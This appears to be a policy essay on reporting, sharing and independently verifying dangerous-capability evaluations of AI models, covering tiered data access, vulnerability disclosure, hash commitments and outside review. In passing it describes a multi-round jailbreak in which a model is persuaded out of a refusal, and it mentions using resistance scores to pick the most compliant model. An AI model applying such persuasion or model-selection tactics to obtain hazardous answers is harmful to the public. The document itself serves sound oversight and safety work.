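Most of the information readers need to judge a test is harmless. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. They cover the threat a test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, how they prompted the model, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded. An attacker gains very little from learning that a test had 48 questions or that two experts agreed on most of the grades.

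Under the STREAM standard, a developer may leave out a sensitive detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. The report should also include a sample question, with the dangerous parts removed if necessary. The standard's example hides the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but keeps the question's form, the rough length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty ranking, so readers can tell what kind of work the model had to do.

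STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes its design openly.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the STREAM standard with reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, before the standard existed. Seven of the criteria were unmet in every report. No report included a sample question, full details of the prompting, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Fear of helping an attacker might explain why a developer withheld its questions, but it can't explain why none specified a result that would have changed its conclusion. Stating that a score below 60% would rule out an ability, for example, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

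*FUSE* divides its material into two tiers. The open tier contains the code, the documentation and prompt templates with the hazardous wording removed, but readers have to request them from the corresponding author. The question banks, full prompts, raw answers and logs are under controlled access. The paper cites the danger of the material and the AI companies' terms of use, which forbid sharing raw answers. Outsiders can inspect the method and see each model's average scores in the paper, but they need permission to recheck the grades.

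*FUSE* also prints a redacted conversation in which a model at first refuses to help and then gives in over five rounds. The redaction removes the temperatures, times and quantities but leaves the user's messages largely readable. It therefore hides the biological details better than the method of persuasion, which might work on other subjects. A reviewer with expertise only in viruses could easily overlook that.

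### Managed access to hazardous data

The researchers who tested the DNA-screening software had redesigned protein sequences that were too dangerous to publish, but other scientists needed them to check the result. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement they made with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.

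The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls and to pass it to another trusted body if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. These are good provisions for an AI test facility to copy, because a protocol can stay dangerous after the project or organisation that produced it has ended. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access.

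Other groups have proposed similar controls. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests, would require extra vetting of anyone in the biosecurity community who wants its most hazardous questions. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes criteria for identifying legitimate users and ways to verify them.

The weakness of the IBBIS system is that approved users receive copies, as UK Biobank's researchers once did. A test facility could keep the committee and tiers but require approved researchers to read the most dangerous transcripts on site.

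### Telling the people who can fix a flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing the details. The usual period is 90 days, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic follows this practice for flaws that Claude finds. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) says that outside security firms help check the findings and notify the maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the practice to open-source software and to closed products that the company has permission to study.

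A disclosure deadline puts pressure on slow makers to repair flaws, but it can also expose users. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November, it knew of repairs to only 629, or about 12%. Publishing every flaw after 90 days would give attackers a long list of flaws they could still exploit, but if Anthropic always waited for a repair, some makers might never bother. In 2015 Google followed its rigid 90-day rule and disclosed a flaw before Microsoft was ready, and the two companies quarrelled over it. A facility could allow one extension when a maker shows that it is working on a repair, and publish the number of extensions it grants.

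There is usually no vendor who can fix a dangerous pathogen protocol, but some biological vulnerabilities can be patched. Microsoft and its partners treated a gap in DNA screening like a software flaw. They worked on it confidentially for 10 months, distributed an update, and published only after screening companies had widely adopted it. A facility that finds a model can get past a biological safeguard should likewise tell whoever runs the safeguard first.

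### Proving that a finding existed

The finder of a flaw can prove when they knew about it while keeping it secret. The facility publishes a cryptographic hash of the file describing the flaw, then releases the file later so that anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a different file with the same hash. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these hash commitments.

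A plain hash is unsafe if outsiders can guess the contents. If a file contains only a whole-number score out of 100, for example, a reader can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The facility should therefore add a long random number before calculating the code:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the finding, *r* is the random number, the two bars mean that they are joined end to end, *H* is the hash function and *c* is the published code. Someone who doesn't know *r* can't check a guess at the score against *c*. When the finding can be made public, the facility publishes *r* and *m*.

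The code proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. A dishonest developer could also commit to two reports, one in which the model passes and one in which it fails, and later reveal only the one it prefers. Numbering every entry in the ledger and requiring the developer to reveal the file behind each one by a deadline would prevent this.

Outsiders can use such a ledger to see when findings are overdue for disclosure. About three weeks after Anthropic's opened, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait, but without the ledger nobody outside the company would have known to ask.

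Testers could also commit to their pass mark before a test and reveal it with the score, which would show that they hadn't changed it afterwards. The method requires someone to keep the original file, because a hash can't show what the model wrote once the facility has destroyed the transcript.

### Whether outsiders can check withheld results

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how hard it is to assess a claim when the evidence is secret. The company said the model had found thousands of flaws in major software, and restricted access to about 50 organisations. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic considered it irresponsible to give details. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the supporting material as a barrage of anecdotes. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, complained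 that the 244-page system card gave no count of the flaws, breakdown by severity or false positive rate.

Anthropic was right to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, but the critics were right that it should have published the statistics, which would have helped readers while revealing very little to attackers. The later disclosures support the claim that Anthropic's models can find thousands of flaws, but they came too late for anyone who had to form a view in April.

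A developer could also use safety as an excuse to hide results that embarrass it. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that concealed bad evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer can sometimes plausibly argue that publishing its data would help a terrorist, which neither of those companies could have done.

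Even honest developers need outside checks. OpenAI's report on its o3 model listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which models picked one answer. Reed and colleagues explain that SecureBio, which helped create the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement, which SecureBio could discover because it had the questions and access to the models.

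The best solution is to let accredited reviewers work inside the facility. They should choose which transcripts to read, because a developer could leave unfavorable ones out of the sample. If 5% of the transcripts contradict the published scores, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The facility can publish a hash of every transcript before the reviewers draw their sample, so nobody can alter or remove files afterwards undetected.

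Such reviews would need better arrangements than most outside evaluators have now. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists secure infrastructure for outside audits among the research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries.

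Giving a reason for each redaction would also make secrecy harder to abuse. A facility could label every redaction "hazard", "privacy", "unrepaired flaw" or "commercial", and have an outside reviewer check a sample of the labels. If most of the redactions in a report were commercial, readers would know that safety wasn't the main reason for them. Another useful rule would let a developer hide how a model did something dangerous, but not the fact that it did.

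Outside researchers should also be able to challenge a refusal to release a result. In an enclave, the person who wants the file released is usually the one who appeals, but a developer that is happy to keep a bad result secret won't appeal.

None of this lets an ordinary reader check the evidence. The public would be trusting reviewers instead of developers, which is an improvement only if the reviewers are independent and can publish their disagreements without the developer's permission.

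### What a bare score tells an attacker

A rule that always reveals whether a model did something dangerous can help an attacker, even if it releases only a score. *FUSE* names the 12 models it tested and reports how well each resisted pressure to give dangerous answers. The scores range from 60.2 to 99.6 out of 100, so anyone who wants such answers can see which model to try first.

How much this helps depends on what the attacker could learn without the table. With a few accounts, someone could try several public models in an afternoon and find a compliant one. A score from a long, expensive test is more informative, since few attackers could repeat the work. If only a few organisations have access to the model, most attackers can't use a high score, though it makes the model's files more attractive to steal.

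Customers and regulators need the same scores to avoid weak models, and a developer has less reason to fix a weakness that nobody knows about. Publishing scores in broad bands would partly solve this. Six of the 12 models in *FUSE* scored below 80, so a band labelled "under 80" would leave an attacker with six candidates instead of one, while still warning a hospital or a ministry about all of them. The facility could also tell developers their scores privately and publish them after a fixed period, as is often done with software flaws. This works if the developer can update the model on its own servers. If the weights are already public, the developer can't fix the copies people have downloaded, and the delay mainly keeps the warning from people who would have acted on it.
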